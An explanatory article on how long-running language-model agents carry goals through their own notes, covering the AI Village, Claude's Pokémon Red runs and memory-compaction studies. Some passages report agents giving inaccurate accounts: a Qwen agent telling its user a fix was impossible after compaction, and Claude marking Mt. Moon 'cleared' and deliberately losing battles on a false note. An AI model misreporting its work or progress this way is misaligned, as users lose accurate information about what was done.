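# Long-running AI agents that keep their own notes: game playthroughs and the AI Village

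## How an agent with no lasting memory works from its own notes

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions and other software carries them out. The actions may be button presses in a game, clicks on a web page or commands on a computer. Since 2024, developers have left such agents running for weeks or months, often in public. Some play through Pokémon games, and others run a vending business. In the AI Village, a charity's project, more than fifteen agents share a group chat and usually get a new goal each week.

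These agents remember almost nothing by themselves. An agent can use what it learned the day before only if that information was stored outside the model, and in most of these projects the stored information is mainly text the agent wrote. The runs are therefore an imperfect test of whether an agent can pursue the same purpose for months, and of what helps it do so when it succeeds.

### Why the agent needs notes

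A model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. In nearly all of these runs the weights don't change, so an agent can lose the same battle forty times and still make its next attempt with exactly the same model.

A model can use information newer than its training only if it is in the context window, the limited amount of text and images the model can take in at one time. In the guide to its coding agent, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that the window holds every message, every file the agent reads and the output of every command. It warns that the window fills fast and that the model performs worse as it fills. A larger window takes longer to fill, but it still fills. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) analyzes a coding session in which the agent nearly filled a window of 176,128 tokens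 (pieces of words) just by investigating the problem, before it had written any of the program its user wanted.

The harness controls what stays in the window. It is the software around a model that gives it observations, tools, instructions and storage, and some writers call it a scaffold. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a system prompt (the standing instructions), sub-agents (separate calls to a model for one kind of task), skills (routines the agent can reuse) and memory. The memory includes notes, which are text the agent writes and can read in later sessions. Depending on the project, they are called a knowledge base, a notepad or a memory file.

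### One full cycle

An agent playing an adventure game might need to open a locked gate. The harness assembles a prompt from the operator's instructions, the list of tools, the agent's notes and the latest events. The model replies with reasoning and an action, such as walking north. The harness presses the matching button, takes a screenshot, adds it to the record and calls the model again. Each round of reading, reasoning and acting is a step, but harnesses count steps differently, so step counts from two projects are only roughly comparable.

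After enough steps, the record nearly fills the context window. The harness then prompts the agent to write down what it wants to keep, and clears the recent record. This step is called consolidation, and in the AI Village it happens about every 40 actions. A new session begins with the same instructions, the updated notes and a fresh screenshot. If the agent came across a gate in the previous session, the model now knows about it only from the notes.

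Notes grow as well, so the agent eventually has to rewrite them shorter. Instead of keeping a notebook, coding tools often have the model summarise the whole session, which they call compaction. In either case, the model must choose what to keep before anyone knows what the next session will need. Woolford and Suzuki describe such a summary as a prediction about the session's future needs. Some harnesses also keep the full log and give the agent a tool to search it, but the agent will search only if it suspects that something is missing.

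### What can carry a goal across the gap

Suppose the agent starts a new session and goes straight back to looking for the key to the gate. At least four things could explain this besides the obvious one, its notes.

The operator may restate the goal in the prompt. The AI Village puts a reminder of the current goal in every agent's system prompt, so an agent there could lose all its notes and still have its goal for that week.

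The agent's environment also preserves information between sessions. A saved game records the player's position, items and victories, so a player who loads it without notes keeps that progress. In one experiment by Karten and colleagues, each round of training loads the saved game from the end of the previous round, so progress accumulates. In programming, the code repository preserves progress in a similar way. The trade publication InfoQ (2026) quotes the practitioner Artem Bredikhin as saying that "every new context window is amnesia". He recommends adding structure: written feature lists, enforced tests, small recorded changes to the code, and a script that starts each session with a working program. A feature list is a kind of note, but a test can reveal a problem even if the agent doesn't remember writing it.

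Other agents and people can also help an agent get back on course. Forgetful agents in the AI Village sometimes get a reminder from a colleague or from a project they left on the code-sharing site GitHub. Without a reminder, the loss can be permanent. The staff say an agent will sometimes drop from its notes the fact that it has a Twitter account, and never tweet again. Karten and colleagues report that people watching the livestream of Gemini's Pokémon games revised the system prompt and the built-in tools by hand.

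Finally, training leaves the model with habits that return in every session without a note. The AI Village gives its Gemini agents a standing instruction never to make more than one tool call in a response, because they kept making that mistake. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, and that engineers changed the harness to compensate. Habits from training can also help. A model trained on Pokémon walkthroughs can probably head for the next gym without needing a note.

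Any of these carriers may keep an agent on task for a month, and watching the agent will not show which one did. Finding out requires changing one carrier while keeping the others the same, as Woolford and Suzuki did for a single decision. Their agent, running on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, had to make text copied from a terminal program come out without stray line breaks. It worked out that it could intercept the program's own copy function and decided to do so. Then its context filled and was compacted. Afterward, the agent built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the copy function could not be intercepted.

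The two researchers froze the session just before that compaction and ran it forward many times with the same files and request, changing how the harness condensed the history. With no compaction, the agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs. With a model-written summary, it did so in 13 of 35. The researchers also designed a method that keeps everything the agent had visibly written, word for word and in order, and adds a tool for searching the full log. With this method, the agent carried out its plan in 24 of 35 runs. On a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, the plan survived in none of 20 runs with summaries and in 14 of 20 with a version of the word-for-word method that could not retrieve the agent's private reasoning. These results come from one decision in one session, so the percentages will not transfer. But every run included the user's request and the files, and these were usually not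 enough for the agent to carry out its plan when a summary replaced the history.

The files did matter, though. Most of the successful runs rebuilt the plan by rereading the program's source code, but some agents read the same lines and concluded that the hook was impossible. Runs that had already restated the plan before opening the key file followed through in 65 of 76 cases, compared with 38 of 86 for runs that opened it without the plan. This comparison is exploratory, and more diligent runs may have done better for other reasons, but it suggests that the notes and the files together helped agents follow through.

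### What repeated rewriting does to a fact

A long run may involve hundreds of consolidations, so small losses add up. As an illustration, suppose each rewrite of the notes keeps a given fact with probability 0.95, independently of the rewrites before. The chance that the fact survives *n* rewrites is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(survival after *n* rewrites) = 0.95ⁿ, so P(20) = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

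The probability that the fact survives falls below one half at the fourteenth rewrite. This result is sensitive to the probability of surviving each rewrite. At 0.99, the fact survives twenty rewrites with probability 0.82, and at 0.92, with probability 0.19. These values are realistic, since *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that most models kept 92 to 100 percent of their computed values after each rewrite of working memory.

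Real notes do not follow the formula exactly, because an agent keeps copying forward the facts it uses every day and can easily cut the ones it isn't using. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries discard exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions first, and the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) warns of the same loss of detail. If that is right, the agent's main goal ("open the gate") should stay in the notes longer than the details that make the goal achievable and explain the agent's plan, such as which of the three tunnels is a dead end.

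*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) measured the cumulative loss in a small experiment. A model read a long document containing twelve facts and periodically overwrote its working memory with a summary. By the end it could recall 33 to 56 percent of the facts, and it recalled the fewest when it summarised most often. The same model with a searchable archive recalled about 95 percent. The model was very small, with 1.5 billion weights, so the gap between the two methods is more informative than either score.

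Rewriting a note can also turn a guess into a false record, an untrue statement that the agent later reads as fact. Suppose the agent playing the adventure game writes, "Probably found the key: something glints in the mill cellar, not checked." A rewrite trims this to "Key probably found, mill cellar," and the next shortens it to "Key found, mill cellar." Each edit looks harmless, but an agent that reads the last version in a later session has no reason to check the cellar, and may spend hours at the gate trying to use a key it never picked up.

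Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this kind of hardening on memory products that turn conversations into stored facts. When a casual remark mentioned that a user called Alice had been promoted, two of the products, mem0 and LangMem, recorded that she had administrator access. They did so for all five wordings of the remark, while a store that kept the conversation verbatim added no such claim. Agents on five different models approved 81 percent of access requests when given the false claim as fact, but between none and 40 percent, depending on the model, when given "Alice is probably an admin".

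But most of Kwon's sentences are hearsay, which seems to get stored as fact more readily than claims marked "probably". A third product, Zep, never stored "probably an admin" as fact in twelve trials, but it did so with rumours in eleven of twelve. Telling the rewriting model to preserve the speaker's doubt cut wrongful approvals from 45 to 10 percent. The risk that "probably found" becomes "found" therefore depends on the wording and the software, and a careful harness can reduce it.

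Woolford and Suzuki saw a related distortion that did not involve hearsay. In 26 of their 35 summaries by the Qwen model, the model wrote flatly that the agent's plan could not be done, although the agent had concluded that it could. Some agents then treated this conclusion as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" a claim that appeared only in the summary. Others checked the code again and rejected the conclusion. Among the Qwen runs, a negative summary had no clear link to the outcome.

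### Predecessors

Giving a model an external memory predates the public runs. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues put 25 agents in a simulated town and kept a list of sentences recording everything each one perceived. Before each action, the software retrieved the entries that scored best on recency, importance and relevance. A few times a day, the model drew broader conclusions, called reflections, which went into the same list. The researchers gave one agent the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and over two simulated days word spread and five agents turned up. The agents' common errors were failing to retrieve the right memory and embellishing it, and both recur in later projects.

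*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that stored programs instead of memories. The agent used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building, by writing short pieces of code. When a piece of code worked and a second call to GPT-4 confirmed this, the harness saved the code in a skill library for reuse. GPT-4's weights never changed. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and in none of three without it. The harness included the overall aim, to discover as many diverse things as possible, in the prompt each time it asked for a new task, so the aim never depended on the library.

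*Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, ran groups of between 10 and more than 1,000 agents in Minecraft. The report warns that small errors can compound. For example, an agent asked what it is eating may answer "a bagel" when it has none. That answer goes into later prompts, and the agent stops looking for food. Other agents can pick up such errors in conversation. Altera partly addressed the problem with a module that compares an action's expected result with its actual result, and agents with the module collected more items than agents without it.

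### What kind of evidence the public runs are

Those projects included comparison runs, but most public ones do not. A Pokémon playthrough is usually a single run by one model, so nobody can tell how much of the result was luck, and the conditions often change during the run. An early comparison of the Claude and Gemini playthroughs, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, cautions that "this is not a rigorous benchmark" because the two models had different harnesses and Gemini's operator was still adjusting his during the game.

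Sources disagree about how much the harness matters. *Research Notes*, an anonymous account of running three models on Pokémon Red, found that results depended heavily on the tools supplied. The AI Village ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different general-purpose harness for four months, and its staff noticed no major difference in competence, though they did not measure it. They do expect harnesses built for one game to make a dramatic difference to play.

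Much of the record also comes from viewers. One account of Claude Fable finishing Pokémon FireRed in just over 50 hours, working from screen images alone, is a comment in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*. People who watch a stream for months write about what struck them, so strange failures are more likely to be reported than uneventful play. Such accounts can establish that a failure happened and show in detail how it unfolded, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. The AI Village staff say that they, too, miss a great deal of what their agents do and can surface only a fraction of it. They have opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers.

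## Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red in 2025

The best-known public run began in late February 2025, when Anthropic started streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt to finish Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game. The stream showed the model's reasoning beside the game, so viewers could see the agent write a false note and what it did with that note over the next few days.

### Origins

David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build agents, took up the project in June 2024. He says in a recorded interview, MLOps Community's *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), that he wanted to practise building agents himself and chose the most enjoyable setting he could think of. A colleague had already connected Claude to Pokémon as a quick test. Hershey tried some published designs, including the one behind Voyager, the Minecraft agent, and then wrote his own harness.

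Hershey returned to the project whenever Anthropic released a major model. Claude 3 Sonnet never left the house where the story begins, according to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet got outside and wandered around, and an updated version in October 2024 got as far as its first Pokémon. He considered streaming that version but thought it would make a 12-hour experiment at most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it acts, was the first to beat Gym Leaders, the game's bosses. Anthropic included a chart of its progress in the release announcement.

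Most tests of language models at the time asked a question and graded the answer. Hershey wanted to know how a model handles many hours of work in which it has to take in new information and change its approach. He explained in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he could have programmed a route through the game, but this would have tested only whether Claude can follow instructions, which he already knew. So he gave it little help. Anthropic had not trained Claude to play the game, but Claude had learned a good deal about Pokémon in its general training, and some of that knowledge later misled it.

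### The original harness

The agent had three tools. One pressed the Game Boy's buttons, another edited the agent's notes, called the knowledge base, and the third walked the character to a point on the screen that the agent chose. After each move, the harness returned a screenshot and facts read from the game's memory, such as the character's location and badges and the health of its Pokémon. Liu, in a technical write-up of the first stream, adds that an overlay marked the squares the character could walk on.

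The knowledge base had four sections, for current status, progress, objectives and inventory. It was in the prompt at every step, so the agent never had to look anything up. The rest of the record was short-lived. After every 30 actions, the agent summarized them, and the summary became the first message of the next session. When Hershey gave his interview, the agent had taken 16,884 actions in about three days, so it was writing a summary about every eight minutes. To last a day, a fact that appeared only in the summary had to be carried through nearly 200 rewrites. Hershey added the knowledge base because summaries bloat if the agent tries to keep everything in them.

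After each summary, a second copy of Claude, which viewers called the critic, checked the notes for contradictions, outdated entries and gaps, and sent its comments to the first copy. Hershey's standing instructions told the agent to rely on the knowledge base instead of what it remembered about Pokémon, because he had found that those memories often hurt more than they helped. The drawback was that the agent had to trust its notes even when they were wrong.

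The agent's notes were sometimes wrong from the moment it wrote them. In an entry that Liu reproduces, the agent recorded that it was at the entrance to a Pokémon Center, a free clinic for Pokémon, when it was outside an ordinary house. It discovered the mistake a few steps later, when it tried to go in and nothing happened. The notes that did lasting damage were about things the agent could not check so easily.

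### The obstacles and the runs

In Pokémon Red, the player guides a young trainer around a map seen from above, catching creatures and making them fight. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight Gym Leaders, and with all eight badges can go on to a final series of battles. If all the player's Pokémon faint, the player "blacks out", loses some money and wakes at the last Pokémon Center they used, and then has to walk back from there.

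Mt. Moon, a cave with several levels joined by ladders, lies between the first badge and the second. Many of the ladders lead nowhere useful, so the player has to remember which ones they have tried. The cave leads to Cerulean City, where the second Gym Leader lives. The next road runs south from the city, but it stays closed until the player has gone north to visit a character named Bill. The player then reaches it by walking through a house and out of the back.

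The map also has ledges that a player can jump down but not climb. Van der Velde reports in *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red is going as well* that the agent finally got through the house after dozens of hours in Cerulean City. It then jumped off a ledge to talk to someone outside the gym and was trapped in the city again.

The chart in Anthropic's announcement comes from a run before the model's release. An early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the first Gym Leader within hours and the second some days later, according to an Anthropic post that Futurism reprinted. It later beat a third. The three badges took about 35,000 actions, which Bradshaw (2025), in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, estimates as 140 hours of play.

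The public stream did worse. After a brief test, the first full run needed 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon. At the pace Hershey gave, that is about 18,000 actions and 600 consolidations, or roughly half the run. The agent had two badges when Anthropic abandoned the run at 35,000 actions. A second full run followed, with a new memory system. (Bradshaw counts the test and so calls these the second and third runs, while other viewers call them the first and second.)

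Two runs by nearly the same model used the same number of actions but ended one badge apart. Luck probably explains some of the difference. The person running the stream seems to have thought so too, telling viewers that "some runs just are cursed" and polling them on whether to start again.

### The wall in Cerulean City

The first full run ended in Cerulean City. The viewer MrCheeze, commenting on Bradshaw's post, writes that by then the knowledge base was almost entirely false, both about the agent's progress and about how to get further. The agent kept searching the city's southern wall for a way out. According to Bradshaw, it was stuck because it never worked out that it had to talk to Bill. The two accounts are compatible, because the road it needed does lie to the south, but nothing on the southern side of the city would have opened it.

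In Cerulean City, Claude 3.7 Sonnet walked in circles, entered the same buildings again and complained that the game might be broken. It still had not stopped when Anthropic lost patience. Anthropic had praised the model for trying multiple strategies and questioning its assumptions, but Hershey told Engadget that it would still act on a guess for hours, whereas earlier models would have continued more or less forever.

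### Losing on purpose

For the next run, the agent could create any number of text files, load the ones it needed and unload the rest. It kept files on strategy, goals and each area it explored. This improved its navigation a little, but it also let the agent make a much more elaborate mistake, which Mills describes in detail in *The Blackout Strategy*.

About 25 hours into Mt. Moon, the agent lost a battle and blacked out. It woke at the Pokémon Center outside the cave's entrance, but concluded that it had come out on the far side. It added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achievements, deleted its notes on the route through the cave, and tried to walk to Cerulean City. The model's general knowledge made things worse. It correctly knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, but the game uses that name for the road on both sides of Mt. Moon, so the agent searched the wrong side for a path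 that does not exist.

Whenever Claude wandered back into the cave, it thought it had accidentally gone backwards. The quickest way to undo this was to black out again, so it began deliberately letting its Pokémon faint and wrote a file named "mt_moon_blackout_strategy" to guide itself. Mills quotes its reasoning that "my best option now would be to deliberately lose a battle". Claude blacked out this way at least eight times in a row, sometimes after making real progress towards the exit.

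Checking the result did not reveal the agent's mistake. Its notes falsely said that it had already passed through the cave, and this one entry made accurate information from the game seem to support its plan. The agent expected to wake at a Pokémon Center, and it did. It also expected to be on Route 4, which the location shown by the harness would have confirmed. Mills notes that it celebrated each blackout as a success.

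The agent lost battles on purpose because it was trying to reach Cerulean City, the correct next destination. Some viewers called this misalignment, meaning that the model was pursuing ends its operators had not given it. Mills disagrees, and the record supports him. The agent's goal had survived several hundred consolidations, helped by the list of objectives and by reminders in the prompt that it was playing Pokémon. The agent at the southern wall also kept its goal across sessions, and was looking for the road to the third badge. Continuity of purpose also requires changing methods that don't work, and the agent failed to do this in both runs.

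The agent did drop a smaller goal, getting through Mt. Moon, because it had wrongly marked that goal as complete. A friend whom Bradshaw quotes at length saw this as the central weakness of the new run, because no memory system helps an agent that decides it has succeeded and deletes its files. In this harness, a goal was most at risk when the agent believed it had achieved it, because it then had no reason to keep the notes that might have shown its mistake.

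### The pull of familiar places

The agent could also fail to act on an accurate note. MrCheeze saw it record that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through a barrier on the eastern side, then try the barrier again every time it came into view. MrCheeze attributes this to the model's even temper, since impatience would make a player give up on a wall.

He also noticed a more general bias towards places that the notes mentioned often. On one level of Mt. Moon, the agent reached a second ladder that it had rarely found before. It immediately ran back to the first ladder, which it had seen hundreds of times, to see whether that one led anywhere. An explorer should prefer places that its notes rarely mention, because a long entry about a place usually means little is left to discover there.

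The harness may have encouraged this. In the first run, the prompt included all the notes at every step, and each failed visit gave the agent more to write about the same place. A place where it had failed ten times could easily take up more of the notes than one it had never seen. If frequent mentions of a place draw the model's attention regardless of what the notes say about it, then careful records of dead ends will send the agent back to them. That would explain what MrCheeze saw, but this is one viewer's observation, and nobody reran the stream without the repeated mentions to see whether the agent would go elsewhere.

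Bradshaw quotes a friend who suggested that pressing buttons at random would eventually finish the game. Commenters pointed out that this would take absurdly long, and Bradshaw added a correction but still thought that a little more random exploration would have helped Claude.

### The critic

The critic was meant to catch such errors, but at first it made the Route 4 mistake worse. According to Mills, its feedback was emphatic that the agent had beaten Mt. Moon and should be able to walk straight to Cerulean City. This is not very surprising, since the critic looked for inconsistencies in the notes, and the entries that could have contradicted the rest were already gone.

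But the critic also ended the episode. After the agent had spent nearly 70 hours in and around Mt. Moon, the critic identified that it was stuck in a loop. The agent then went through the cave and came out in Cerulean City. MrCheeze, who had put the chance of recovery at basically zero, thought that Hershey had prompted the critic specifically to break loops. If so, it makes sense that the critic caught the loop but did not correct the false entry. It could spot the loop from the agent's repeated actions and lack of progress, but correcting the entry would have required the agent's location on the map.

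A reader of Mills's essay suggested checking the agent's plan in a different way, by describing it to a copy of Claude that has seen almost none of the notes and asking whether it sounds sensible. That copy would not inherit the false entries, but it might well share the confusion about Route 4, which came partly from training. Mills doubted that extra machinery would get the agent through the game. The agent had taken a little over three days to get through Mt. Moon with the old memory system and a little under three with the new one, and he thought only a better model would make a large difference.

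Two runs are too few to settle that, but later runs give his view some support. Claude Opus 4.5 got through the cave in about 1,000 steps, and Hershey had removed the critic by the time Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, as *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* and its commenters report. He had also changed other parts of the harness.

### Whether people get stuck in the same way

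Bradshaw judged Claude's play to be worse than a six-year-old's, and compared its 140 hours for three badges with an average of 26 hours for a person to finish the whole game. Several commenters objected. The 26 hours come from a website where players log their own times, so the figure leaves out everyone who gave up, and probably many who were embarrassed by how long they took. One commenter, at the age of eight or nine, had been unable to leave the first room, where Claude 3 Sonnet also got stuck, because the player has to stand on the exit mat and press down. Another player quoted in the discussion had, like Claude, misread a blackout. After losing all their Pokémon at Mt. Moon as a child, they assumed the game was over and deleted the saved file.

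Human players, including adults, also get stuck. Commenters described grown-ups who rarely play games getting stuck in the opening tutorial, and argued that games seem intuitive only because their makers test them on people repeatedly. A reporter for The Information got lost in Mt. Moon at age eight. In *On Getting Unstuck*, a 2026 essay, a player describes being stuck in Final Fantasy X for years and failing one of its puzzles even with a printed walkthrough. Press coverage of Claude's troubles also got the route wrong. Landymore's *One of the World’s Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck* says the agent needs to cut down trees to leave Cerulean City, but players only get the move for that in the next city.

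So the claim about six-year-olds is weak, and nobody has tested it with a child that age. The commenter who had been trapped in the first room would have accepted a comparison with nine-year-olds. He also suspected that Claude's planning was not so bad and that its real handicap was its memory, especially of what it had seen. Hershey likewise told an interviewer that the model was still poor at understanding the screen, and Landymore quotes him saying that it often tried to walk into walls. Some of the 78 hours in the first run must therefore be due to Claude's trouble understanding the screen rather than to poor notes.

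The comparison is also uneven in other ways. Claude could not ask a parent or search the web, as a stuck child usually can, but it had a navigator, a readout of its location and a general knowledge of the plot, which a child in the 1990s did not have. Poor vision also does not explain the deliberate losses well, since the harness gave Claude its location in text.

The objection explains how a player gets stuck better than it explains why Claude stayed stuck for so long. One commenter had played Pokémon as a child without knowing English, pressing buttons to see what they did and forming wrong theories about half of them. The commenter recalled that after failing a battle about five times in much the same way, a player begins to suspect that something is wrong and tries something else. Viewers of the stream thought Claude behaved more like the agents in Vending-Bench, a test in which agents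 run a simulated vending business and often fail to recover from loops.

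## Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 and the first completed game

The four Claude models that followed 3.7 Sonnet on the stream got no further in the story. They were quicker to reach the same two obstacles, a gym behind a small tree and the basement maze of the Team Rocket Hideout, but then spent months on them. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, got past both and won all eight badges. Opus 4.6 made the same progress in far fewer steps. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 finished the game, a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished Pokémon Blue with more help from its harness.

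### From writing notes to using them

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took notes diligently but seldom acted on them. Viewers used to guess whether it would read its notes, and which part. It also made little use of events more than a few messages old, even when they were still in its context window. Opus 4.5 kept track of roughly the last 15 minutes of play and consulted its notes for anything older. If it had written down how it reached a place, it could follow those directions to return.

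The content of the notes also improved. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares two models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had filled 31 files, largely with what characters in the game had told it, and two of the files covered the same caterpillar Pokémon. It was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files, sorted into directories, and had earned three badges. One file listed lessons from its failures, such as to try every entrance to a maze of spinning tiles because each leads somewhere different. Another entry recorded that a wall was solid for 20 squares and gave the step at which the agent had confirmed this.

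But good notes may be a result of progress as well as a cause of it. An agent stuck in the second town has little to write about except what the townspeople say, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also much worse at seeing the screen than Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports a cleaner comparison on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, where the models had the same setup and summarized their own context. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent no matter how much summarizing the harness allowed, while Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent and Opus 4.6 reached 84. The Opus models may just be better at searching, but Sonnet's unchanged score suggests that it gained nothing from continuing after its first summary.

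The memory system on the Pokémon stream also changed when Claude Opus 4 took over, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's many memory files to a single one. This tidier arrangement was not enough by itself to get Opus 4 any further in the story.

A longtime viewer compared Opus 4.5 to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and relies on constantly writing notes. Opus 4.5 depended on its notes so heavily that a good one could let it play a stretch of the game about as well as a person, while one wrong assumption could cause it to lose days. If anything, Claude was more limited than a person with this kind of amnesia, who can often still get better at a skill by practising it. Claude could not, because its weights were fixed.

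### Where the notes helped Opus 4.5 and where they did not

The player enters the fourth gym by cutting down a small tree. Opus 4.5 knew that the move Cut was involved, but it was looking for an open path and walked past the tree in plain view. It spent about 8,000 steps, or four days, circling the building and at times tried to cut through the roof. It then gave up and went to the Team Rocket Hideout, which players can do first. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once.

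Opus 4.5 spent about 9,000 of those 13,000 steps at one spot in the Hideout. The only way forward was over two arrow tiles on its left, but it was trying to reach a goal to the right. It visited the spot dozens of times and noticed the arrows on fewer than five of those visits. The maze was still easier for Opus 4.5 than for earlier models, because Hershey had changed the harness to label these tiles as obstructions and to wait until the character stopped spinning before taking the screenshot.

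Better notes could do little about either problem, because the agent never noticed what it needed to write down. The same weakness caused far more trouble in Silph Co., an office tower where the player needs a Card Key to open the doors. The key lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Opus 4.5 was the only Claude model that treated items on the ground as worthless, and it often failed to see them even though the harness labeled them. When it did see the key, which was rare, it often mistook it for an irrelevant character.

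The agent rechecked the floors for weeks. It took just over 50,000 steps in the tower, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. Then, on one more trip, it picked up the key for no apparent reason. Nobody established why the belief about floor items lasted so long. The cause could have been in the notes, but because other Claude models did not share the belief, it may have been a habit from this model's training, which clearing the notes would not have removed.

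Viewers expected the Safari Zone to be worse. The large park ejects players after a fixed number of steps, so an agent has to explore it over several visits. Opus 4.5 finished it in about 8,000 steps by searching systematically and recording where it had been. It found Surf, the move that lets the player cross water, but left behind the Gold Teeth, which it had mentioned earlier. In exchange for the teeth, a character in the nearby town gives the player Strength, a move that pushes boulders and is required to finish the game.

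The agent realized its mistake only after its next long struggle, more than 100,000 steps later. It then followed its stored notes back through the park and quickly reached the teeth. This is one of the clearest cases in the Pokémon runs of the agent using a note for a purpose it did not have when it wrote the note. Claude knew from its training that it needed the teeth for a trade, and it used the notes to find its way to them. If the route was in a separate file, the agent would not have had to rewrite it at every consolidation, which may be why it survived so long.

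In between, Opus 4.5 had to get through the Cinnabar Mansion, a ruined house with switches that open some barriers and close others. It could not work out which barriers a switch had moved, and it kept making mistakes and writing them down. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* compares its eventual success to monkeys typing Shakespeare. Finding the key it needed took 112,000 steps, about half of its run.

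The same model with the same habits needed fourteen times as many steps in the mansion as in the Safari Zone, probably partly because its notes about the mansion went out of date. The paths through the Safari Zone don't change, so a correct note about them stays correct, whereas a note that a barrier in the mansion is open becomes false as soon as the agent presses another switch. To keep its notes useful, the agent needed to record the rule connecting switches to barriers, which it never worked out.

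### Opus 4.6 and the missing switch

Opus 4.5 took roughly 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles, and Opus 4.6 took about 30,000. Most of this nearly sevenfold difference comes from Silph Co. and the mansion, where Opus 4.5 spent 162,000 steps. It spent only about 40,000 on everything else, not many more than Opus 4.6 needed for the whole journey. Viewers who compared the two runs by time also traced 45 of the 50 days saved to those two places. Opus 4.6 avoided both long delays, though with only one run of each model, that may be partly luck.

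Opus 4.6 spent months in Victory Road, a cave where the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. The later puzzles had too many squares for this, and the agent began to doubt that there was a switch at all.

*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes this to eyesight, describing the model as unable to see the switch. A viewer disagrees in the comments, saying that Opus 4.6 could see that one tile looked different but took it for decoration or an unimportant item. At one point the model wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped it with the next puzzles, but it then deleted the note while cleaning up its memory.

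If one viewer's recollection is right, Opus 4.6 failed partly because it deleted too many of its notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had kept everything, including two files on caterpillars. Opus 4.6 kept a short, useful set of files, which meant repeatedly judging what it would no longer need. The commenter points out that a child who reaches Victory Road already remembers what an item looks like, so would not confuse it with a switch. An agent without visual memory has to write the difference down and keep the note.

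The viewer also blamed the agent's reasoning. The agent sometimes thought to find the right tile before moving any boulders, but then got distracted by a ladder and went back to pushing boulders at random. Someone looking for a special tile should first check the only one that looks different, even without knowing what it is.

### How Opus 4.7 finished the game

Hershey gave Opus 4.7 two new tools, one for zooming in on part of the screen and one for saving full or partial screenshots to look at later. The zoom seems intended for the switches in Victory Road, but Opus 4.7 could see them without it. The saved screenshots let the agent check visual details it had not put into words. In Cerulean City, it walked past the Pokémon Center because it mistook the building for a shop. When it found the real shop, it went back to its screenshot and worked out which building must be the Center.

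The agent could see the switches but still found the puzzles hard. In one, it knew from its notes and screenshots that there was a switch to the left, but it took nearly a day to realize that it should keep pushing the boulder left. Once it had solved a puzzle, its notes were good enough for it to solve the same one again efficiently, which it did several times without needing to. It then lost a close match in the final battles, remembered to buy healing items before trying again, and won.

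Opus 4.7 was also quick to leave a task when it got stuck. In Silph Co., it mistook a door for a conveyor belt, could not work out where to use the Card Key, and went off to do something else. It recognized the door when it returned. In Rock Tunnel, it left to fetch Flash, a move that lights up the tunnel for human players. This wasted time because the harness already marked the walkable squares. One commenter thinks it would have done better to persist, since it was having no more trouble than earlier models had.

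The same commenter says Opus 4.7 moved back and forth between dungeons it could have solved one at a time, and suggests the raw step data show this happening more than in other runs. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* found that Opus 4.7 broke out of loops faster than Opus 4.5 but was, if anything, a little more stubborn than Opus 4.6. Both accounts could be true if Opus 4.7 held on to particular ideas even while readily leaving places.

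These episodes suggest a rough rule that leaving helps when the agent has misread something in front of it. At the gym and at the door in Silph Co., every further attempt started from the same misreading, and going away let the agent look at the scene afresh. In Rock Tunnel it had misread nothing and simply needed more attempts. An agent may not be able to tell which situation it is in, because a door it has misread looks to it like an ordinary obstacle. Leaving is less risky if the notes include the unfinished task and the way back, and Opus 4.7 did return to what it had left.

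### How much of the win was due to the model

Opus 4.7 played with a different harness from its predecessors, and nobody has run the older models with it. The most important change for comparing the runs is that Opus 4.7 could enter longer sequences of buttons in one step. Earlier versions of the harness limited these sequences to prevent mistakes. A commenter who followed the run suspects that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. If so, its lower step counts are weak evidence of greater efficiency. Opus 4.7 could also press the A button several times in one step during menus and dialogue, so it escaped the cave's random battles in fewer steps and they took up less of its context window.

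Along with the critic, Hershey had removed hints for understanding the screen and some general advice in the prompt, which made the game harder. The new tools explain little of the win. Opus 4.7 rarely used the zoom in the decisive parts of the game, and *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* judges that the saved screenshots helped only slightly. The switches had stopped the previous two models, but Opus 4.7 could see them and treated them as switches. Better vision is therefore the most likely reason that it finished, though the longer button sequences may have helped too.

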